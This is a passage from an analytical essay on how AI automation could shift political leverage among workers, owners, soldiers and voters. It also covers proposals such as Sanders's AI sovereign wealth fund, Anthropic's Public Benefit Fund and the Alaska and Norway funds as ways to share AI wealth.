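The rows for workers add up to between about 0.9 million and 17.5 million people with leverage. Including their dependants at today's ratio roughly doubles these numbers, to between 0.5% and 11% of the population. Much of this leverage would be over clients and employers, so fewer people would have leverage over the government.

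| Group | People today | People who might keep leverage | Needed for a stoppage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care aides and childcare workers | 5.1–6.8 million | Near 0 to 1 million | Most workers, and most potential replacements | Low |
| Teachers and teaching assistants | 6.8 million | Near 0 to 4.1 million | Most workers, and most qualified replacements | Low |
| Licensed health and legal workers | 8.5 million | 0.9–8.5 million | Enough to leave too few licensed people | Medium for the headcount, low for leverage |
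| Clergy | 0.4–0.6 million | Near 0 to 0.4 million | Clergy whom congregations won't replace | Low |
| Performers, artists and people in sport | 0.6–1.0 million | 4,000 to 100,000 | Most stars in one league or industry | Medium |
| Soldiers and police | 2.3–3.4 million | 14,000 to 3.4 million | About 80% now, over 99% if machines replace most of them | Medium for the headcount, low for leverage |
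| Staff of the three leading AI companies | 13,000–17,000 | A few hundred to 17,000 | The experts AI cannot yet replace | Medium now, low after automation |
| Shareholders | About 76 million families | A few dozen founders and others with control | Whoever controls the board | High for ownership, medium for control |
| Owners of computing chokepoints | Shareholders of about 11 main suppliers | Perhaps a few hundred executives and controlling owners | Sometimes one supplier | Low |
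| Voters | About 240 million eligible citizens | Nearly all or none, depending on who enforces the result | Usually a majority of those voting | High for the headcount, low for leverage |

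## Whether these groups would side with everyone else

By the highest of those estimates, workers who kept leverage and their dependants would make up about 11% of Americans. The other 89% would depend on people with leverage giving up some of their own gains to help them.

Groups with power have had several reasons to share it. Some needed more supporters. In 1867 Britain's Conservative government, competing with the Liberals, roughly doubled the electorate by giving many urban working men the vote. Others feared a revolt or a rival. An army that distrusted the company that made its robots might likewise look for support among voters. Belief matters too, since the men who gave women the vote had little reason to fear an armed revolt by them.

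Family ties would give people with leverage a personal reason to help only a small part of the population. If a million Americans kept leverage and each cared about 20 relatives, those relatives would number at most 20 million, or about 6% of the population. People with leverage could also give their relatives money without changing anything for everyone else.

### Why winners prefer a small coalition

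The political scientist William Riker explained why a group might gain by leaving others out. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), he considered contests in which one side gains only what the other loses and the winners can divide the prize as they like. He argued that well-informed players would form a minimal winning coalition, one just large enough to win.

Suppose five equally strong groups are competing for $100 billion in AI taxes, and any three can decide who gets it. An equal split would give each group $33.3 billion in a coalition of three, $25 billion in a coalition of four and $20 billion if all five shared it. Including people without leverage would reduce each member's share without making the coalition stronger.

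A larger coalition can be worthwhile if partners might leave. If each partner has a 90% chance of staying, a loyal member of a three-group coalition can expect 0.81 × $33.3 billion = $27 billion, compared with $24.3 billion in a four-group coalition that can survive one departure. If the chance is only 80%, the larger coalition is better, at $22.4 billion against $21.3 billion, but the extra partner would still be a group with leverage.

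Riker's argument applies best to money and other benefits that a coalition can keep for itself. If three groups secured an honest election, they would find it hard to stop everyone else from benefiting. Some limits on automation, such as a slower pace of AI development, would affect every worker, while others, such as the dockworkers' contract, protect only one group.

### Why elites have shared the vote

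In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution. In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority that can revolt only in some years. The rich can offer money in a dangerous year, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger passes. The vote is a more convincing offer because, by assumption, the rich cannot take it back and poor voters will tax them every year.

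Suppose the rich can transfer at most $10,000 a year to each poor person, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. If *q* is the chance that any future year is dangerous, payments made only in dangerous years are worth

$10,000 × (1 + 9*q*)

to each poor person when the danger arises. The vote is worth $100,000. If a revolt would leave each poor person $40,000 better off, payments are enough to prevent it when *q* is at least one third. If dangerous years are rarer, the rich have to share the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. They later corrected the proposition behind this result, in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018).

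Making the threat of revolt weaker has a different effect from making it rarer. If automated policing reduced the value of a revolt from $40,000 to $8,000, a single year's payment would prevent one. If a revolt could never succeed, the rich in this model would have no reason to offer anything.

*Workers of the World, Unite!* finds strong statistical support for the revolt theory in European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolt. It also finds some evidence that war led to voting reforms. However, revolutions abroad could have spread democratic ideas as well as fear, so the test may not completely separate the effects of the two.

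Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, explain why an elite could choose to share the vote even if it feared no one. Suppose 100 people can vote and the government has $1 million to spend. Candidates offer the 40 undecided voters $25,000 each, and the other 60 get nothing. Sewers would cost the same $1 million and be worth $8,000 to every resident. If another 900 people could vote, 400 voters might be undecided, and candidates could offer each of them only $2,500. Candidates would then do better by promising sewers. The 60 voters who got nothing would therefore gain from extending the vote, and they outnumber the 40 who would lose.

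British spending fits this account fairly well. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell over the same century. Rich city dwellers had good reason to want sanitation, because cholera spread from poor districts to theirs. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may also have helped.

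Lizzeri and Persico's mechanism could still work if revolt were hopeless, as long as members of the elite chose their government by voting and shared some danger with everyone else, which might be a pandemic or a reckless AI release. Lizzeri and Persico also mention industrialists' need for educated workers as a motive, but automation would remove that need. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, proposes that elites also want to encourage people outside the elite to invest. Automation could weaken this motive, because those people might have little left to invest.

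### When owners would choose repression

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a government that acts only for owners of capital. Automation makes revolt more likely by increasing inequality between owners and workers. The government can slow automation, provide public services that rebels would lose, or pay for repression. Public services become more expensive as automation spreads, because there is more inequality to offset, while repression costs a fixed share of output.

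When machines do almost everything, the best tax rate for owners who choose redistribution is 50%, which leaves them at most half of output. If repression cost 30% of output and left a 5% chance of revolt, owners could expect to keep 0.95 × 70% = 66.5% of output, so they would choose repression. If it cost 60% and left the same chance of revolt, they could expect to keep only 38%. Redistribution would then be better for them if it kept the chance of revolt below 24%.

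Owners in this model therefore redistribute when the threat is weak and repress when it is stronger. The model excludes threats so weak that redistribution would remove them entirely. It also assumes that owners choose one policy or the other, but governments can use both, as Brazil's did in response to land protests in the 1990s.

The same reasoning applies to a coup against an elected government. With full automation, owners would prefer a coup once taxes exceeded 33.5% in the first example, or 62% in the second. The model assumes that owners could act together and that the coup would succeed. It doesn't treat soldiers or engineers separately, but their refusal to cooperate would make repression more expensive. If their refusal raised the cost of repression from 30% to 60% of output, voters could tax owners almost twice as heavily before owners preferred a coup. A small group could therefore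 protect millions of people without sharing its own income.

### Automation as a political choice

In Jacobs and Zamparelli's *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (2025), voters choose how much firms automate. Automation can raise output while reducing the share that goes to wages, so each household's preference depends on how much of its income comes from work and how much from capital. The example below shows average income per household in thousands of dollars. All households earn the same wage. One owns a fifth of the average capital, and the other owns ten times the average.

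| Automation | Output | Wages | Capital income | Household with little capital | Rich household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 60 | 40 | 68 | 460 |
| Highest output | 110 | 55 | 55 | 66 | 605 |
| Excessive | 108 | 38 | 70 | 52 | 738 |

If most households own little capital, a majority will choose low automation and give up some output to protect wages. If votes depend on wealth, rich households may choose so much automation that output falls. Jacobs and Zamparelli find that concentrating wealth further strengthens both effects. They also find that, under plausible conditions, a competitive market automates more than is best for society.

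In the example, a household with more than a third of the average amount of capital gains from moving from low automation to the level that maximizes output, so wider share ownership would weaken opposition to automation. The majority would also have less reason to slow automation once wages had almost disappeared, because people with few shares would then gain more from rapid automation and high taxes on its profits. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Roy and Saha in which voters end up with either full automation and redistribution or moderate automation and no redistribution.

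### Where the groups' interests meet

The table compares pairs of groups on three questions. Entries marked E are based on something the groups have done, and the others are inferred from the groups' interests.

| Pair | Slowing automation | Taxing AI profits | Keeping elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders and staff | Partly agree: many staff and two companies backed preparations for a possible slowdown (E) | Both lose if staff own shares | Staff may need elections more once AI can replace them |
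| Actors and AI safety groups | Agree on some limits (E) | Actors gain if the money goes to their audiences; safety groups may differ | Probably agree |
| Dockworkers and people without jobs | Partly agree, but the dockworkers' contract protects only its members (E) | Probably agree | Probably agree |
| Soldiers and people without jobs | Agree about robot police, perhaps not about other work | Agree unless they compete for the money | Mixed: Egypt's army refused to attack protesters in 2011 but removed an elected president in 2013 (E) |
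| Large shareholders and licensed professionals | Disagree about laws that keep people in jobs | Disagree unless the professionals own many shares | Professionals need lawmakers to keep those laws; shareholders may fear taxes |
| Chip suppliers and AI companies | Both could lose sales | Both lose, but each wants the other to pay | Unclear |

None of the entries on taxation is based on evidence. Stock ownership could divide people with similar jobs, since an engineer with $10 million in AI stock may have more in common with a founder than with an engineer who has none.

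### AI politics in 2025 and 2026

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly.

Concern does not always lead to action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Among those who had not read a political message about AI and automation, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. A pessimistic message increased support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. Optimistic and balanced messages reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, which may help explain why politicians have been slow to campaign on the issue.

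Chueri and Törnberg found that AI and work took up well under 1% of speeches in the 33 parliaments they studied, even in early 2026. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work, while between 80% and 86% from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. The most common topic in calls for regulation was copyright and protection for the media and creative industries, at 36.1%, ahead of protecting workers from displacement, at 27.2%. Writers and musicians already have organisations and legal rights to defend, which may help them get attention before other workers do.

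A governing party has also gained votes where AI created jobs. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compares US counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. It estimates that an increase of about 0.1% in the share of vacancies for AI jobs raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points. Moderate voters rewarded the party in power for a stronger local economy, and the new jobs attracted educated workers who tended to vote Democratic. The Democrats held the presidency at the time, so the result does not show that AI generally helps the left. The study also covers a period of hiring, so it cannot show how voters would react to mass unemployment.

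Party competition could divide workers who might otherwise cooperate. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, predicts that Democrats will campaign against AI more readily than Republicans, partly because young urban office workers are more exposed to it. Republicans could reply that data centres create manual jobs elsewhere. An electrician who builds data centres and an accountant whose job is threatened by AI might then vote for opposing parties.

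### What alliances have won

Cross-party alliances over AI have had more success blocking proposals than passing new ones. In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Republican governors, Democratic officials, unions, child-safety groups and populists such as Steve Bannon opposed the plan, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The vote preserved the states' power to pass their own laws but gave workers no new protection. Voters in some places also blocked data centres in November 2026.

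Safety groups and actors got less from their alliance in California. Leicht notes in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that safety advocates sought the support of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. California enacted a narrower law in 2025.

Leicht argues that safety groups face a difficult choice over such alliances. If they join unions in opposing automation, they may lose access to politicians who favour AI. If they avoid both sides, their proposals may attract too little support to pass, and a single organisation that takes a side could make the rest look partisan.

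Religious leaders have joined some of the broadest alliances. In October 2025, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed a statement with leading AI scientists, Bannon and Susan Rice, a former Obama adviser. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that development would be safe and the public supported it. No government has adopted the ban.

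People with different reasons for opposing a proposal can still reject it together, but to pass a tax on AI profits they would have to agree on who should pay, how much, and who should receive the money.

### How to break an alliance

A ruler can sometimes defeat an alliance by satisfying one member. Middle-class and working-class reformers in Britain had campaigned together for the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the share of men who could vote from about 12% to 17%, mostly by admitting the middle class. In 1848 the Chartists, a working-class movement, gathered in London to demand votes for all men. Tens of thousands of people, many of them middle class, enrolled as special constables to help keep order.

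Small groups are cheap to buy off. Suppose an alliance demands $1,000 for each of 300 million people, or $300 billion in total, and cannot succeed without 10,000 robot technicians. The ruler could offer each technician $1 million to leave, which is 1,000 times what the alliance had promised them and would cost $10 billion in total. If the alliance could succeed without the technicians, the ruler would have to buy off another group too.

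Members of a coalition can sometimes persuade a partner to refuse a deal. Two days before the Senate vote in 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to a five-year limit on state AI laws with exceptions for protecting children and artists. Other opponents of the plan objected, and she withdrew from the deal the next day.

In August 1980, striking workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, Poland, won a pay rise, and their leader, Lech Wałęsa, declared the strike over. Strikers from smaller workplaces protested that the government would crush them if the shipyard went back to work, and enough shipyard workers stayed to continue the strike. Two weeks later, the government agreed to allow independent unions across the country. But in December 1981 it imposed martial law, and the army obeyed. The new union, Solidarity, did not regain legal status until 1989.

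An alliance becomes easier to break if its members lose leverage one after another. Suppose any three of five groups can force a government to make concessions, and machines replace one group each year. At first, the government must buy off three groups to prevent this, but it needs to buy off only two after one year and one after two years. After three years, it can ignore the two groups that remain. Groups that expect to be replaced late may be tempted to wait, but they would then have too few partners.

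Like the police commanders in the selectorate example, technicians who expect machines to replace them have reason to doubt a promise of lifetime pay. They might do better to demand elections and courts, which could enforce the promise later and would also protect other people. In return, people who had already lost their jobs could not strike in support of the technicians, but they could vote for a government that kept paying the technicians.

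## Giving more people a share in AI

People without leverage would depend less on those who have it if they already owned part of the AI companies. In 2026, politicians and executives proposed several ways to arrange this. The proposals differ most in who receives the income, who votes the shares and who can cancel the arrangement.

| Design | Who receives the income | Who votes the shares | Who can cancel it |
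|---|---|---|---|
| State fund | The government, which may pay residents a dividend | A ministry, central bank or commission | Lawmakers |
| Individual accounts | Each account holder | Usually the asset manager | Lawmakers can stop new deposits, but taking existing balances would mean confiscation |
| Employee or pension ownership | Workers or pensioners | Usually trustees, sometimes the workers | The employer can stop adding shares but usually can't take back those already earned |
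| Company-run charitable fund | Whoever the company chooses | The company or nobody | The company's board |

Britain's Labour government opened a Child Trust Fund, containing at least £250, for every child born from September 2002. The next government ended the scheme for children born after 2 January 2011, when the oldest account holders were eight. Children who already had accounts kept their money.

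No individual owned a stake in Sweden's wage-earner funds. From 1984 the government taxed companies and used the money to buy shares for five regional funds, whose boards had a majority of employee representatives. When a new government abolished the funds in the early 1990s, no Swede lost a personal payment, because the funds had never made any.

### Half of the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious American plan on 18 June 2026. It would create a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. Companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI would owe a one-time tax of half their stock, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The tax would cover data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI models. A company with other businesses would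 have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* justifies the tax by calling AI a public resource built on many generations' books, art, research and conversations.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half of a company's votes, the commission could block an ordinary proposal but could not pass one alone.

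Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, or about $20,600 for each of 340 million Americans. It suggests starting with a 5% annual dividend, which would pay each person more than $1,000. A more cautious 4% dividend would pay about $820, roughly three days' pay at the average American wage. That would cost $280 billion a year, less than 3% of what American employers now pay in wages. The fund would have to grow more than 40-fold for a 4% dividend to replace those wages.

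If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money. Selling 4% of its holding each year would reduce its stake from 50% to 33% after ten years and 22% after twenty. Spending the income could therefore leave the public without the power to block decisions.

The tax would also take half of the AI shares that pension funds hold. Someone with $10,000 of AI shares in a retirement account would lose $5,000 but gain a $20,600 stake in the public fund. On these figures, only people with more than about $41,200 in AI shares would end up worse off.

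The bill had no number when its text appeared, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and Congress had not passed it by December. Policy analysts quoted by The Center Square warned that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. The bill tries to limit avoidance by treating some foreign companies as American, but it could still discourage investment, because investors in a start-up would expect the company to owe half its stock once its AI receipts passed $200 million.

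### Smaller and voluntary stakes

Sam Altman has suggested a public stake of 5%, compared with the 50% Sanders wants. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value every year, in shares, into a fund for all citizens. If the fund kept every share, it would own half of each company after about 28 years.

OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a wide range of investments and could pay the returns to citizens. The paper left open where the money would come from, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Leddy reports that Anthropic has also called for national sovereign wealth funds.

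President Trump called for an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, though not because of AI. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one. The administration has instead taken stakes in individual companies, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it got a large claim on profits but little control.

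Brad Gerstner, a technology investor, led the campaign for Trump Accounts, the individual accounts that Congress created in July 2025. The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track the stock market. Gerstner has also proposed that AI companies voluntarily transfer shares to benefit the public. Neither his proposal nor Altman's 5% proposal binds any company.

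### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic has already set shares aside. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced on 18 October that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic reported in a stock market filing eight days later that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares, and the filing did not mention a vote. Those shares were worth about $75 billion at the 20 November closing price, which Zinner gives as $88.91.

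The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises another 50%, starting from the $83 offer price. The first three thresholds are about $125, $187 and $280, and passing all three could raise the fund's stake to roughly 11%. The price must close above a threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and even then the board can decide to add nothing.

Anthropic owns the fund outright, and the fund's shares carry no general vote. Under the terms filed in October, Anthropic's board decides who receives money until it approves a separate governance structure. The terms also allow the shares to be sold or given away, but Anthropic has promised not to use them for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company because that form allows different kinds of giving, including direct payments to particular groups. EconoTimes cites an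 Associated Press report that limited liability companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations.

Workers displaced by AI are one possible group. If the fund spent 4% of its value each year, it could pay a million of them about $3,000 each. But they would have no legal right to the money and no vote on how the fund spends it. They would be in a weaker position than ordinary Anthropic shareholders, who can at least sell their shares.

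Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Anthropic estimates that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good, including through this pledge, the new fund and a programme that matches employees' donations. The founders' pledge covers Anthropic shares worth about $120 billion at the November price, but they choose when to give and to whom. Giving the shares away would not reduce the founders' voting power.

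The table compares the sums if each amount went equally to 340 million Americans. The founders and Anthropic have not proposed doing this.

| Source of money | Value | Per American | Per year at 4% | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's 50% stake | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 | Bill introduced, not passed |
| A 5% stake in the same companies | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 | Altman's suggestion |
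| Anthropic's fund | $75 billion | $221 | $9 | Shares contributed, board controls spending |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $120 billion | $353 | $14 | Personal pledges |

The values depend heavily on share prices. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic goes public* that the usual $1.5 trillion figure for Anthropic is a press calculation that depends on which shares are counted.

### Whether a dividend creates its own defenders

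Alaska has paid residents a dividend since 1982. Its Permanent Fund receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. The state constitution bars lawmakers from spending the money paid in, but they can spend the fund's investment earnings, which pay for the dividend.

The dividend quickly became popular. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and about 83% said no. But in 2016, after oil prices collapsed and left the state with a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

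A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled against them, finding that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year and that the governor could veto it. Walker ran for re-election in 2018 but withdrew shortly before the vote, well behind in the polls. Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and back payments for the cuts, but the legislature never approved the back payments. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first in 1982, when $1,000 bought more than three times as much.

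Alaskans have kept their state dividend for more than four decades but have not protected its value. They also disagreed about the alternatives, since a larger dividend would have meant either less money for schools or a new state income tax. The same disagreement could arise over AI dividends if wages disappeared, and income tax revenue with them. Fortune (2026) reports that Texas and New Mexico have used their state funds mainly for education.

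A national AI dividend of $820 a year could still change votes. British pensioners won back a winter payment of £200 to £300. But a dividend mainly gives people a reason to defend themselves, and they would need elections or courts to do so. If a ruler no longer needed votes and could easily suppress protests, 340 million people would have no way to stop him from cancelling the payments.

Direct ownership could give workers some leverage while employers still need their work, by helping them hold out in a strike. If Americans could sell their $20,600 shares of Sanders's fund, the money would replace about 15 weeks' pay for someone on the average wage. An $820 dividend would replace about three days' pay.

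### What Norway can do with its votes

Norway's oil fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025 and owned around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Parliament aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year on average, which covers roughly a quarter of the government's budget. Norwegians benefit through public services and lower taxes rather than personal dividends, so a government that wanted to keep the money would have to cut services that almost everyone uses.

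The central bank unit that manages the fund also votes its shares, but the fund seldom owns enough of a company to decide the result. In November 2025 the unit voted against a plan to pay Elon Musk up to $1 trillion in Tesla stock. The fund owned just over 1% of Tesla, and more than 75% of the votes cast supported the plan.

Owning shares can also make a government more cautious about using its power. In the same month, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's rules for excluding companies on ethical grounds, pending a review. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules could force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Selling would have reduced the fund's future income if those companies kept growing. A country that depended on dividends from AI companies would have even more to lose from a dispute with them.

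### Why profit sharing would only partly restrain automation

Workers who owned shares in their employers might slow their own replacement. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) tests this with a model in which workers are also the firms' customers. A firm that replaces a worker saves on wages, but the worker then has less to spend, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

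Suppose seven equal firms pay workers $100 for each task, and AI can do it for $30. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage elsewhere, so each automated task reduces workers' income by $70. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. The firm that automates the task saves $70 but bears only a seventh of the lost sales, or $5.

AI also costs money to install, and each further task is harder to hand over. If the installation cost rises evenly from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last, each firm automates 65% of tasks, stopping when the next would cost $65 to install. The firms' combined profit would be highest if they all stopped at 35%, where the $35 installation cost and the full $35 in lost sales add up to the $70 saved. Every firm can see this, but each makes more profit by automating beyond 35%, whatever the others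 do.

Paying workers a share of profits makes a firm bear slightly more of the damage. When sales fall, profits fall too, so workers receive less and buy less, which reduces sales again. Using Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula, the example gives these results:

| Share of profits paid to workers | Lost sales each firm takes into account, per task | Tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | 65% |
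| Half | $6.36 | 64% |
| All | $8.75 | 61% |

Even if workers received all the profits, firms would automate far more than 35% of tasks, because workers spend part of their income outside the industry and most of the rest at their employer's rivals. For the same reason, firms would not share profits voluntarily, since a firm that gave its workers $1 would get back only about 7 cents in sales.

A basic income or a tax on profits would not slow automation in this model, because neither changes how much a firm gains by replacing one more worker. A tax of $30 on each automated task, equal to the revenue a firm's six rivals lose when it automates the task, would bring automation down to 35%.

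Workers in the model have income rights but no control rights. A single owner who controlled all seven firms would take the whole $35 loss into account and stop automating at 35% without a tax. A public fund that controlled every firm in an industry could in principle do the same, though it would have to resist raising prices. Sanders's fund would own half of the companies that sell AI, but the firms that use AI to replace workers would mostly have other owners. To slow automation, the fund's commission would have to persuade AI companies to charge more or sell less.

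Employee ownership with some control has a discouraging precedent at United Airlines. In 1994, its pilots, mechanics and other staff accepted lower pay in return for 55% of the company and three of its twelve board seats. United filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and the employees' shares became worthless. Workers who owned shares in an AI company but worked elsewhere would face less of this risk, because the shares would probably rise in value as AI took over jobs like theirs.

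### Governments that own what they regulate

Public ownership of AI companies would give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. DeHaven says the government could not then regulate neutrally, because it also buys from these companies, taxes them and can prosecute them. If a safety rule reduced the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by 10%, Americans would lose $700 billion, or about $2,060 each. Companies could use that figure to campaign against the rule. Norway avoids much of this conflict because its oil fund invests only outside Norway.

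A public owner might also want stricter rules, since an AI disaster would harm the whole country as well as the fund. Sanders intends the commission to use its votes to block harmful decisions. But whoever controlled the commission would have a large say in every major American AI company. A president who could fill the commission with loyal members would gain leverage over the people who build AI, and the public could end up with less protection than before.

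DeHaven also rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose governments put revenue from resources they already owned or controlled into their funds. Sanders's bill would instead take shares from private investors, who would probably challenge it in court as a seizure of property. Sanders responds that AI companies took the public's creative work first.

If AI companies fell in value, people who had come to rely on the dividend would lose income. A 60% fall in AI shares would cut the $820 payment to about $330. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would not lose a purchase price. Norway's and Alaska's funds reduce the risk from a fall in any one industry by owning many kinds of assets. An AI fund could do so only by selling AI shares and giving up the votes attached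 to them.

None of these American plans promises regular payments to people in other countries. The argument that AI comes from humanity's collective knowledge also applies to them, since AI companies trained their models on writing from around the world. Shared among about 8.2 billion people, $7 trillion would come to roughly $850 each, or $34 a year at 4%. Other governments could buy AI shares themselves or tax what AI companies sell in their countries. But poor countries could afford few shares, and a small country that taxed AI heavily might need the companies' AI more than the companies needed its customers.
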